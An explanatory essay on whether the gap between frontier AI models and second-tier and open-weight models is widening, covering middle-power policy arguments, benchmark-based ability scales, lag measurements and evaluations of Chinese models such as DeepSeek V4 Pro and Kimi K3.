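# Whether the gap between the best and second-tier AI systems is widening, and why it matters for middle powers

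## The argument and the terms it depends on

A few American companies build the most capable AI models. Most other countries rent those models or use weaker ones. Researchers and politicians disagree about whether the gap between the best models and the next best is growing, and about what a country loses if it has only the next best. The dispute matters most to middle powers, which are countries such as France, Japan, India, Canada and the United Kingdom that have considerable economic and scientific strength but cannot match the United States or China in building the most capable models.

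A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, whether or not the public can use it. As of December 2026, the leading developers are three American companies, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Developers withhold some models from the public. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) describes how Anthropic extended access to its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, while the public got a more limited version, Fable. The three companies also keep their best models closed, meaning that customers send requests to the developer's service and never get a copy of the model.

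Chinese developers follow some months behind, and several of them (DeepSeek, Alibaba with Qwen, Moonshot with Kimi, and Z.ai with GLM) publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American companies also release some, including Meta's Llama models and two that OpenAI released in August 2025. But the best open-weight models available to Europeans increasingly come from China, according to *造，还是投降？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

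Middle powers mostly buy or download their AI systems. A few have their own developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. These developers' models belong with the open-weight ones in the second tier, where systems are capable and general-purpose but measurably behind the frontier. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, suggests the G20 without the United States and China as a rough list of middle powers. The competition economist Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that the term "middle power" labels Europe as inferior before the discussion has begun.

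### Models, weights and computing power

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. It writes answers, computer programs or plans by repeating that step. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines as the learned parameters of a trained model. A model has billions of weights, stored in a set of files. Anyone who has the files can run the model, alter it, and keep it after its developer stops supporting it.

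Training compute is the arithmetic used to set a model's weights, and inference compute is the arithmetic used to run the model once they are set. A common rule of thumb for the simplest models is six operations per weight for every token (a fragment of a word) of training text, and two operations per weight for every token the model generates. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Generating a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, so training takes as much arithmetic as generating about thirty billion such answers.

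That ratio explains much of the politics. A country that downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training and pays only to run it. But running it for a whole economy is expensive, since a single task can take millions of tokens, so even a country that trains nothing has to own or rent data centres.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, which lets researchers compare different models on one scale. Claims that a gap is growing or shrinking are usually claims about benchmark scores.

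### Four premises

The best-known statement of the worry is *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in February. In past technological revolutions, they write, countries behind the frontier could adopt new capabilities gradually and catch up. They expect AI to be different because a country can use its lead to extend it. More computing power lets its companies train better models, which attract more users, and the revenue from those users buys more computing power. By their figures, the United States and China together have 90 percent of the world's computing power, employ 70 percent of its top machine-learning researchers, and attract more than twice as much AI investment as all other states combined.

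Combined figures for the United States and China hide an imbalance between them. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, puts the US share of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters at about 75 percent in May 2025, and China's at 15 percent. China has a slight lead in top researchers. According to CFR's *AI's Economic Winners*, 37 percent work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones. China therefore has at least as many top researchers as the United States but a fifth of the computing power, so the two look like one bloc only from the viewpoint of middle powers such as France or India.

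Taken apart, the argument that middle powers must have the best models needs four premises.

1. Growth: the gap in capability between frontier and second-tier models is getting wider.
2. Value: the extra capability is worth a great deal, in money or in security.
3. Denial: a government or a company can withhold that capability from a country, and might.
4. No substitute: a country without it has no other way to get the same results.

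Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. The gap might widen only on problems that few businesses face, such as research mathematics. It might widen on common problems while American companies keep selling to any country, in which case a middle power could still buy access. Or the US government might cut a country off, and that country's engineers might get nearly the same results by running an open-weight model ten times and keeping the best answer.

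The value and substitution premises are easy to confuse. The value premise is about how much better the stronger model's results are, while the substitution premise is about whether a country can get those results without it, by using a national model, a model built jointly with allies, a specialised system, or more computing power on a weaker model.

The argument depends least on the premise that the gap is growing. A steady gap of a year would also hurt middle powers if a year were decisive, for instance in finding flaws in software before attackers do. If the gap is growing, the second tier's position gets worse with time, so waiting does harm too.

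Of the four, Winter-Levy and Leicht are firmest about denial. They argue that every query to a frontier system depends on infrastructure that a handful of American firms control, and that the US government can restrict access to it through export controls or sanctions. The government did so temporarily in June 2026, four months after the essay. They are more careful about value. In February they wrote that a cut-off would do limited damage for now because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces depended on frontier AI, but they expected that to change. On growth, they say only that the gap between the frontier and national developers such as Mistral "shows no sign of narrowing", which is a weaker claim than that it is widening. They leave open whether followers will still be able to imitate cheaply and trail by a year or so. They think the success of any national strategy depends above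 all on how much frontier capabilities matter compared with the second best.

The paper's claim that AI capabilities, unlike weapons or energy, cannot be stockpiled is true of closed models. But a country can store open weights indefinitely and run them on its own machines, though they become outdated as newer models appear.

If each of the four premises had a 70 percent chance of being true, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance that all four are true would be about 24 percent (0.7⁴) if they were independent, and 70 percent if they were either all true or all false together. This difference matters because the premises do depend on one another.

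Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, had already described one such link. Leicht treats the "frontier capability gap" as an unknown, along with the military usefulness of AI and the scarcity of American-controlled chips. If the best closed models stay well ahead of anything a country can freely obtain, a government that restricts access to them gains an advantage over its rivals and leverage over everyone who needs them, but restriction achieves little if followers can reproduce the models and publish them within months. A widening gap therefore makes denial more tempting. There is also a link to substitution, since Leicht notes that even China might publish fewer models if widely available ones prove too easy to misuse. The fallback would then get worse just when countries needed it.

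When the essay appeared in July 2025, DeepSeek lagged roughly half a year behind the frontier. In Leicht's view, Chinese and open models were catching up in performance, but American developers dominated agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), and China's shortage of computing power looked likely to hurt it most there.

A middle power's sensible choices depend on whether the great powers share their AI models. If both restrict access, it has to align with one of them, make itself too useful to abandon, and show that it can protect what it receives. If both sell AI as a commodity, it needs only enough revenue to keep buying. The hardest case is a mixed one, in which the United States keeps a lead and restricts access to its best models while China, six months behind, offers its own cheaply to anyone. A middle power may then settle for the Chinese models and later find that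 it needed the capabilities the United States had restricted.

A Carnegie paper from October 2026 turned the same idea into a planning tool. It calls the advantage of the best systems over open-source or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium", and combines it with the speed of progress to get four scenarios. Leicht has also made a much stronger version of the argument in an interview with Tom Reed, predicting that the owners of frontier AI will keep extending their lead when economies come to depend on it as a basic input, and that everyone else will remain a customer, or worse.

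### The case that second-tier models are enough

The opposing argument is that a country could lose very little even if frontier models are better and the gap widens every year. Much of the work people want done, such as translating a contract, answering a customer or writing routine code, has a standard beyond which extra capability adds little. Second-tier models keep improving, so they do a growing share of work to that standard, whatever happens at the frontier. Once a model is good enough for a job, price, control over the system and skill in using it matter more.

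Several people hold something like this position, and they reject different premises.

The Belgian writer Caudron argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that the value of AI for Europe lies in having the most useful models, not necessarily the most powerful ones. On security, Caudron argues that no superpower could use AI as a weapon of domination without bringing down the world order it lives in. This argument relies heavily on deterrence and doesn't address the threat from criminals. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, considers value from the user's side. Developers in Africa choose models based on cost, availability and how much control they keep, and the race that concerns them is over diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use.

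In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) denies both that the gap is growing and that the best systems lack substitutes. Caffarra argues that open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, have significantly narrowed the performance gap with Silicon Valley, and that companies in Europe and the United States are adopting them widely. Some evidence supports the claim about adoption. The think tank ORF Middle East cites figures from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many competing models. Chinese-origin models rose from under 2 percent of its weekly token volume in October 2024 to over 45 percent by April 2026. However, those shares measure the amount of text processed, and a cheap model can process a great deal of low-value text. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since Xiaomi had three times OpenAI's share there, which would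 be strange for the market as a whole.

Another way to challenge the substitution premise is to accept that frontier capability matters and propose that other countries build it. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* says that countries pooling their computing power could probably produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up afterwards would probably take significantly more investment.

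The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, mostly does not belong in this group, though she sounds as if she does. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in September 2026 she told the European Parliament that Europe need not develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. If the value is to come from using American frontier models, her position depends on Europe keeping access to them and leaves open whether weaker models would be good enough.

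Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has attacked that bet, and has an obvious commercial interest in doing so. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his case that whoever owns a closed model sets the price, the permitted uses and the versions that stay available. A supplier can therefore partly or wholly deny a customer access without any government ordering it to. Open weights remove most of that power, but someone else still decides whether there will be a next version and under what licence. Chatham House judges reliance on foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than reliance on foreign closed ones, but warns that it may still leave them dependent.

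### Three gaps

People who disagree about "the gap" are often talking about different gaps.

The gap between the United States and China is the difference between the best American model and the best Chinese one, counting both open and closed models. This is the gap that matters for military rivalry and export controls on chips.

The gap between closed and open-weight models is the difference in capability between the best closed model and the best model that anyone can download, whichever country it comes from. Developers' decisions about whether to publish their models' weights affect this gap as much as technical progress does. If the leading Chinese developers kept their next models closed, open-weight users would fall further behind at the next American release, even if Chinese developers had kept pace. A strong American open-weight release would help those users even if nothing changed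 in China.

There are two gaps between frontier countries and middle powers, one in the AI they can build and one in the AI they can use. The capability a country can use is the highest among its national model, the best open-weight model, and the best closed model it can still access. Let F be the capability of the frontier, N that of the national model, and O that of the best open-weight model, all on one scale. While a country has access to closed models, it works at or near F. If it loses access, it drops to the larger of N and O, and its loss is F − max(N, O). For most middle powers O is larger than N, so the gap between closed and open-weight models determines that loss. As long as the United States leads and the best open-weight models are Chinese, this gap cannot be smaller than the one between the United States and China.

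Winter-Levy and Leicht, who see no sign of narrowing, and Caffarra, who sees the gap narrowing, can both be right because they compare different systems. Winter-Levy and Leicht compare Mistral and Cohere with American and Chinese frontier systems, which is a gap in building. Caffarra compares open-weight models with Silicon Valley's. Huxiu describes an unnamed Mistral customer that replaced the French company's models with Qwen, GLM and Kimi running on European servers and halved its costs. The switch is bad news about what France can build, but it did not reduce what the customer could use.

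## How the distance between AI systems is measured

Subtracting one model's capability from another's, as in F − max(N, O), requires scoring both models on the same scale. A single benchmark provides such a scale only for a short time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. If a benchmark is hard enough for the newest models, weaker models all score close to zero on it. Researchers therefore have to combine many benchmarks to compare models over several years.

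### From test results to one scale

Averaging the percentages would not work, since a weak model tested only on easy benchmarks could score higher than a strong one tested only on hard ones. Psychologists had the same problem with tests for people and solved it with item response theory, which separates a test taker's ability from the test's difficulty, as the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* explains.

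The US government's AI evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the simplest version. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73 percent of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 27 percent of the time if it is one unit below.

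Evaluators can't observe a model's ability (θ) or a task's difficulty (δ) directly, so they estimate both by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty estimate, so solving it is evidence of high ability.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. Statisticians call this version the Rasch model. *Models*, a chapter in the Stanford textbook, lists this independence from the choice of test as one reason for the Rasch model's special status.

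CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task, as in chess ratings. The conversion appears in a joint report with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026 CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task (10^(460/400)).

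How much that matters depends on how hard the task is. If DeepSeek solves a task 10 percent of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 61 percent chance. If DeepSeek solves it 50 percent of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93 percent chance. If DeepSeek solves it 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5's chance is above 99 percent, a difference few users would notice.

A single ability score also doesn't show how much the gap varies by field. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek scored 97 percent on a mathematics competition, against 100 for GPT-5.5, but 32 percent on hard cybersecurity challenges, against 71. CAISI gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A government that mostly wanted help with cyber defence would give cybersecurity more weight and find a larger gap.

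The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on the same idea, but it uses models' overall scores on whole benchmarks. Epoch AI combines 41 of them. Each benchmark has its own curve, which one can write as

expected score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. Epoch AI explains that on a steep benchmark a little extra capability raises the score a great deal, so the benchmark is likely to saturate quickly, while a shallow one can separate models over a wider range. Models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one tie the two together. That makes it possible to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they have no test in common.

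The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Because steepness varies, an ECI point, unlike a CAISI point, does not correspond to a fixed change in odds. In Epoch AI's example of what a few points can mean, GPT-5 nano, with an ECI of 138.8 at the time, solved 8 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and GPT-5 mini, three points higher, solved 19 percent.

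### Score gap and lag

When all models are scored on one scale, the distance between two of them can be given as a score gap or a lag. The score gap is the difference in points between their scores on the same date. The lag is how many months ago the best model at the time had the score that the weaker model has now.

For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in the table that Epoch AI published that spring. The first model in the table to reach that level was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025 and which scores 153.5. The best model before it, GPT-5 Pro, scores 150.2. Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged the frontier by 153 days, or about five months.

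On 20 April the best model available was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7, which put the score gap at 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4, and the score gap rose to nearly eight points, while the lag rose by three days.

These scores are estimates, and Epoch AI revises them as results come in. In its data of 1 September 2026, the same two score gaps had become 7.6 and 10.7 points, although the models had not changed. The lag was still five months, because it depends only on which successive frontier models score above Kimi K2.6, and the revision did not change that.

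But lag has its own weakness, because researchers define catching up differently. The margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score overlaps with the margin on Gemini 3 Pro's, so it is uncertain which model is better. To account for such uncertainty, Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results and recalculates the index many times. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. By that rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. The average would be six months if the best estimate of the open-weight model's score had to be higher than the frontier model's.

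The lag also depends on whether a model is compared with actual releases or with a trend line. The frontier moves in steps, so a straight trend line runs above it in some periods. Epoch AI's trend line passed Kimi K2.6's revised score of 151.0 around the end of August 2025, which gives a lag of 7.6 months, compared with five months when measured against actual releases. If one study reports a longer lag than another, the difference may therefore be due only to method and not to a widening gap.

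Both measures also omit models that developers have not released. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, so the best systems may be further ahead than the published scores suggest.

### Why lag rises and falls

Between open-weight releases, the second tier's lag grows by one day every day, because it is measured from the date the frontier passed the best open-weight model. A new open-weight model can then cut the lag sharply. The table shows this over three months of 2026, using Epoch AI's September scores.

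| Date | Event | Best open-weight score | Frontier score | Score gap | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 released | 151.0 | 158.6 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro released | 151.0 | 161.7 | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 released | 151.0 | 162.5 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 released | 152.0 | 162.5 | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| 15 July | Day before Kimi K3's release | 152.0 | 162.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
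| 16 July | Kimi K3 released | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The release of GLM-5.2 narrowed the score gap by a point and did nothing to the lag, because the new model was still below Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K3 passed Gemini 3 Pro and two later frontier models, and the lag fell by three and a half months overnight. (Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so for anyone who needed to download the model the drop came up to eleven days later.)

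The measured gap can change sharply in a day, so a trend has to come from averages over many days or from the same point in several release cycles. Comparing April with mid-July would suggest that open-weight models were falling behind fast, but making the comparison one day later would suggest the opposite. The gap also varies widely over longer periods. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have lagged American ones by anywhere from four to 14 months since 2023.

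### How a steady lag can hide a growing score gap

If the frontier rises by r points a year and the second tier follows the same path L months later, the score gap is about r × L / 12. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a steady four-month lag means a gap of about 4.7 points. If the frontier rose by 28 points a year, the same lag would mean a gap of about 9.3 points, so the score gap would double even though the second tier took no longer to match each frontier score.

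Epoch AI found that the frontier's pace rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. At those rates, a second tier that stayed four months behind would have gone from trailing by 2.7 points to trailing by 5. If it had instead stayed 5 points behind, its lag would have shrunk from seven and a half months to four.

### From months to hours of work

Task horizon is a more concrete measure of the work a model can do than months or index points, which reveal little about it. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long tasks would take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time.

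Task horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a lag in months translates into a ratio:

frontier horizon / second-tier horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind the frontier on the day of its release. If the second tier follows the frontier's path with that lag, and the frontier's task horizon doubles every 5.5 months, then the frontier's horizon is 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the second tier's. Both inputs are uncertain. The lag on long tasks may also differ from the general lag on the ECI, since second-tier models could do worse on long tasks than their overall scores suggest.

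Even when the ratio stays constant, the difference in hours grows. When the frontier model can handle ten-hour tasks, the second-tier model can handle 5.7-hour tasks, a difference of 4.3 hours. Eleven months later, after two doublings, they can handle 40-hour and 23-hour tasks, a difference of 17 hours. The second tier takes no longer to catch up than before, but the range of task lengths that only the frontier model can handle has quadrupled.

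If progress speeds up, the same lag in months produces a larger ratio between two systems' task horizons. Epoch AI reports that growth in METR's task horizons accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. An acceleration of that size would shorten a doubling time of 7.7 months to 5.5 months, raising the ratio for a 4.4-month lag from 1.49 to 1.74.

### Looking backward and looking forward

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier can be defined in two ways. The backward-looking lag is the time since a frontier model first matched today's best open-weight model. The forward-looking lag is the time open-weight models will take to match today's frontier. A middle power deciding whether it can wait wants to know the forward-looking lag, but only the backward-looking one can be measured today.

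The backward and forward-looking measures give different lags for GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March 2026. Kimi K3 fell just short of it in July, so the backward measure put Kimi K3 4.4 months behind. The forward-looking lag was already almost six months by 1 September and still growing, because no open-weight model in Epoch's data had yet matched GPT-5.4 Pro.

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 online analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures lag at many score thresholds, set every 5 percentage points on most of the benchmarks. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

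The analysts date each result by when the clock stopped. If they used the start date, the lag would seem to be shrinking even if it were not, because the most recent months would include only clocks that had already stopped, and those had run for only a short time.

This method tends to give longer lags than looking only at the newest model's position, because one strong release can cross several thresholds at once, including some that leading models crossed much earlier. For example, using whole-number thresholds on the ECI, Kimi K3 crossed the 153-point threshold 7.9 months after a leading model first did. The lag was 7.1 months at 155 points, 5.3 at 156 and 4.4 at 157. These lags average 6.2 months, although Kimi K3 itself was only 4.4 months behind. The average leaves out 154, which Kimi K3 also crossed, because GPT-5.2 Pro had been the first to cross both 154 and 155, and the analysts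 count each pair of models once per benchmark.

The clocks have two other weaknesses. First, few benchmarks have results for every important model, so the analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold earlier, and they overruled some of its judgements. Second, the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run. Since most benchmarks have results for more closed models than open ones, lucky runs start clocks early more often than they stop them early, which exaggerates the lag.

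### What "widening" can mean

Someone who says the gap is widening could mean the gap in months, points, ratios or hours. It can widen on one of these measures without widening on another, as three simple cases show. The table assumes that each ECI point always raises a model's task horizon by the same percentage, and that the frontier keeps advancing.

| Case | Lag | Score gap | Ratio of task horizons | Difference in hours |
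|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady lag, frontier at a steady pace | Constant | Constant | Constant | Grows |
| Steady lag, frontier speeding up | Constant | Grows | Grows | Grows |
| Steady score gap, frontier speeding up | Shrinks | Constant | Constant | Grows |

In all three cases the difference in percentage points on any one benchmark eventually shrinks towards zero, because neither model can score above 100.

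Which measure matters depends on what the model is for. A health ministry that wants to run a model on its own computers, and knows how capable it has to be, should look at the lag, since that is roughly how long it will wait after a closed model first reaches that level. The score gap matters more to a bank whose attackers use the best model available, because the bank has to defend itself now and a capability that arrives four months later does not help. A software company deciding which projects to hand over entirely to AI would look at the gap in hours, and by that measure it falls further behind a competitor with frontier access even in the mildest of the three cases.

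## What broad capability measurements show

DeepSeek V4 Pro was either two or eight months behind the frontier when it came out in April 2026, depending on the tests. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI ran different tests and found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Other measurements of the gap between open-weight and frontier models vary just as much, and some show the gap growing since early 2025 while others show it shrinking.

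### Measurements in which the lag grows

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months and about 7 points on its index, the ECI. In May 2026, its *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* put the averages at four months and 8 points.

The extra month is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The October average covers almost three years, starting in January 2023, while the May average covers about five months and depends on only a few releases. Kimi K3's release later cut the lag by three and a half months in a single day, so the timing of one release can easily move a five-month average by a month.

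The increase from 7 points in October to 8 in May is even weaker evidence of a widening gap, because Epoch AI re-estimated its scale in between. In October, OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference of about 6 points. By May, o3's score had risen to 147.3 while GPT-5, which anchors the scale, stayed at 150, leaving the same two models less than 3 points apart. The October and May gaps are therefore not measured in the same unit.

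*How far behind are open models?* provides better evidence for a growing lag. It measures how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models have already reached, using about 110 such intervals from 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models are four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot download. In both groups the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published its R1 model, and it has grown since.

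The two groups share no benchmarks, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to have produced the trend. But they use the same models and release dates, and R1 was an unusually strong release, so measuring from January 2025 tends to exaggerate any widening of the gap. The analysis also predates Kimi K3. Excluding non-Chinese open-weight models barely changed the results after July 2024, so since then the gap between closed and open-weight models has in practice been between American closed models and Chinese open ones.

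### Measurements in which the lag shrinks

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a June 2026 copy of the index to measure the lag of 23 open-weight models, each of which outperformed all earlier open-weight models. The lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 only just matched Claude 3 Opus. It fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro and was 3.4 months when GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026.

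The gap in this series is widest within four weeks of the date when the 17-benchmark analysis shows it at its narrowest. Both can be right, because DeepSeek published R1 only 25 days after V3. R1 was 4.3 months behind on a related Artificial Analysis scale, so the wide gap was brief. The gap falls steeply if the trend starts at V3, but much less if it starts at R1.

The Progress Index is a related scale that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, uses it to measure how far open-weight models lag, dating each model from the day its weights became available to download. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. The lag has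 halved since R1 but has hardly changed since Llama 3.1, more than two years earlier.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was much further behind the frontier, at 175 days when it came out on 1 December. A middle power that wanted to run its own copy of a model was therefore about six months behind the frontier if it would not use a Chinese model, and about three months behind if it would.

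K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days at its release and had grown to 93 days by 3 December, 29 days later. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot had caught up with an American model "within 93 days", but catching up had taken 64 days.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, make the strongest claim that the lag is shrinking. They argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover several years, since each benchmark suits the models of its time. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and choose about four benchmarks for each, based partly on popularity and partly on taste. They measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that opened each era. In the reasoning era, the May 2025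 version of R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current agent era, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

Three eras are little evidence for such a rule, and the result depends on which model is chosen to start the third. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it. That is about 30 percent less than 8.5 months, not half. The measure also leaves out frontier progress in the meantime. When Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had already been selling the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro for six weeks.

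### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

CAISI's results for individual benchmarks explain much of the disagreement. The table shows results, in percentages, from its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and its July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | Task | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 95.5 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
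| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | Yes | 79.0 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Yes | 81.0 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | No | 78.0 | 43.8 | 41.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | Partly | 79 | 46 | Not tested |

DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 5 to 7 points on the three public tests and by more than 30 on the other two. SWE-bench and PortBench both test programming, so the subject can't explain why the gap differs between them. The most likely explanation is that developers train on well-known public tests, or on exercises that closely resemble them. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than others. If so, public benchmarks understate the gap.

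Second-tier models seem to do worst on tests that their developers had no particular reason to prepare for, and this may matter more than whether the tests are secret. DeepSeek's largest deficit in the May evaluation, 39 points, was on a public set of cybersecurity challenges that DeepSeek's own report had not featured. A government or company that uses a model on unusual problems of its own should therefore expect a larger gap than the public rankings show.

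Two other features of the tests make the gap look smaller. Some benchmarks are nearly saturated, such as CAISI's three mathematics tests, on which DeepSeek came within 3 points of GPT-5.5. Developers also report some of the scores themselves. In the 17-benchmark analysis, they reported every open-weight result that counted on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard public test.

CAISI, an American agency, took precautions against the objection that it had picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly. It committed to the full set of tests before seeing any results, ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published GPQA score.

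CAISI's method still has weak points. One reader of the 17-benchmark analysis pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores are lower than the official ones, with GPT-5.5 at 79 percent instead of 85. CAISI attributes the difference to how it averages results. This doesn't affect comparisons within its own table, but CAISI scores shouldn't be compared with official ones, and the 17-benchmark analysis excluded CAISI's figures for a similar reason. CAISI also gave every model the same token budget on its longer tasks, which is fair for comparing models at equal effort but may exaggerate the gap for a user who would let a cheap model work for longer. In July, CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so it measured more capability than an ordinary customer could have used.

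The change of tests between May and July causes a bigger problem. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out. That gap is shorter than the eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but much of the apparent gain probably comes from GLM-5.2's better cyber results and from the absence of ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done very badly. On the seven benchmarks outside cybersecurity that both evaluations used, the two Chinese models were within about 2 points of each other.

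### Errors that exaggerate the lag

Other errors make open-weight models look further behind than they are, especially on private benchmarks. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use other companies that host the model and promise not to keep the data. Faults in a host's software can lower the model's scores without being noticed, and *How far behind are open models?* gives this as a possible reason for the long lags on private tests. Hosting faults can't be the whole reason, since CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and still found it more than 30 points behind on PortBench.

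Developers of closed models also have more access than others to the questions in some private benchmarks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. Evaluators send the ARC-AGI questions to closed models through the developers' services, which gives those companies a chance to see them. If this access raised closed models' scores, those models would have passed each threshold too early, and the measured lag would be too long.

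Missing results can bias the lag in either direction. If nobody tests the open-weight model that first reached a score, the measured lag ends at a later model and is too long. If the missing model is a closed one, the measured lag starts at a later model and is too short. Evaluators generally test more closed models than open ones, so the measured lag is usually too long. For example, the analysts had no comparable ARC-AGI-2 result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A score like the one CAISI measured would have added intervals of about five months and of eight or nine months, and the analysts said such results could change their estimate.

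These errors probably explain part of why the gap is eight to ten months on private benchmarks but four to six on public ones. They seem unlikely to explain most of it, because CAISI's evaluation avoided the hosting problem, used one private test that no developer had seen, and still found a gap of eight months.

### Had Kimi K3 caught up?

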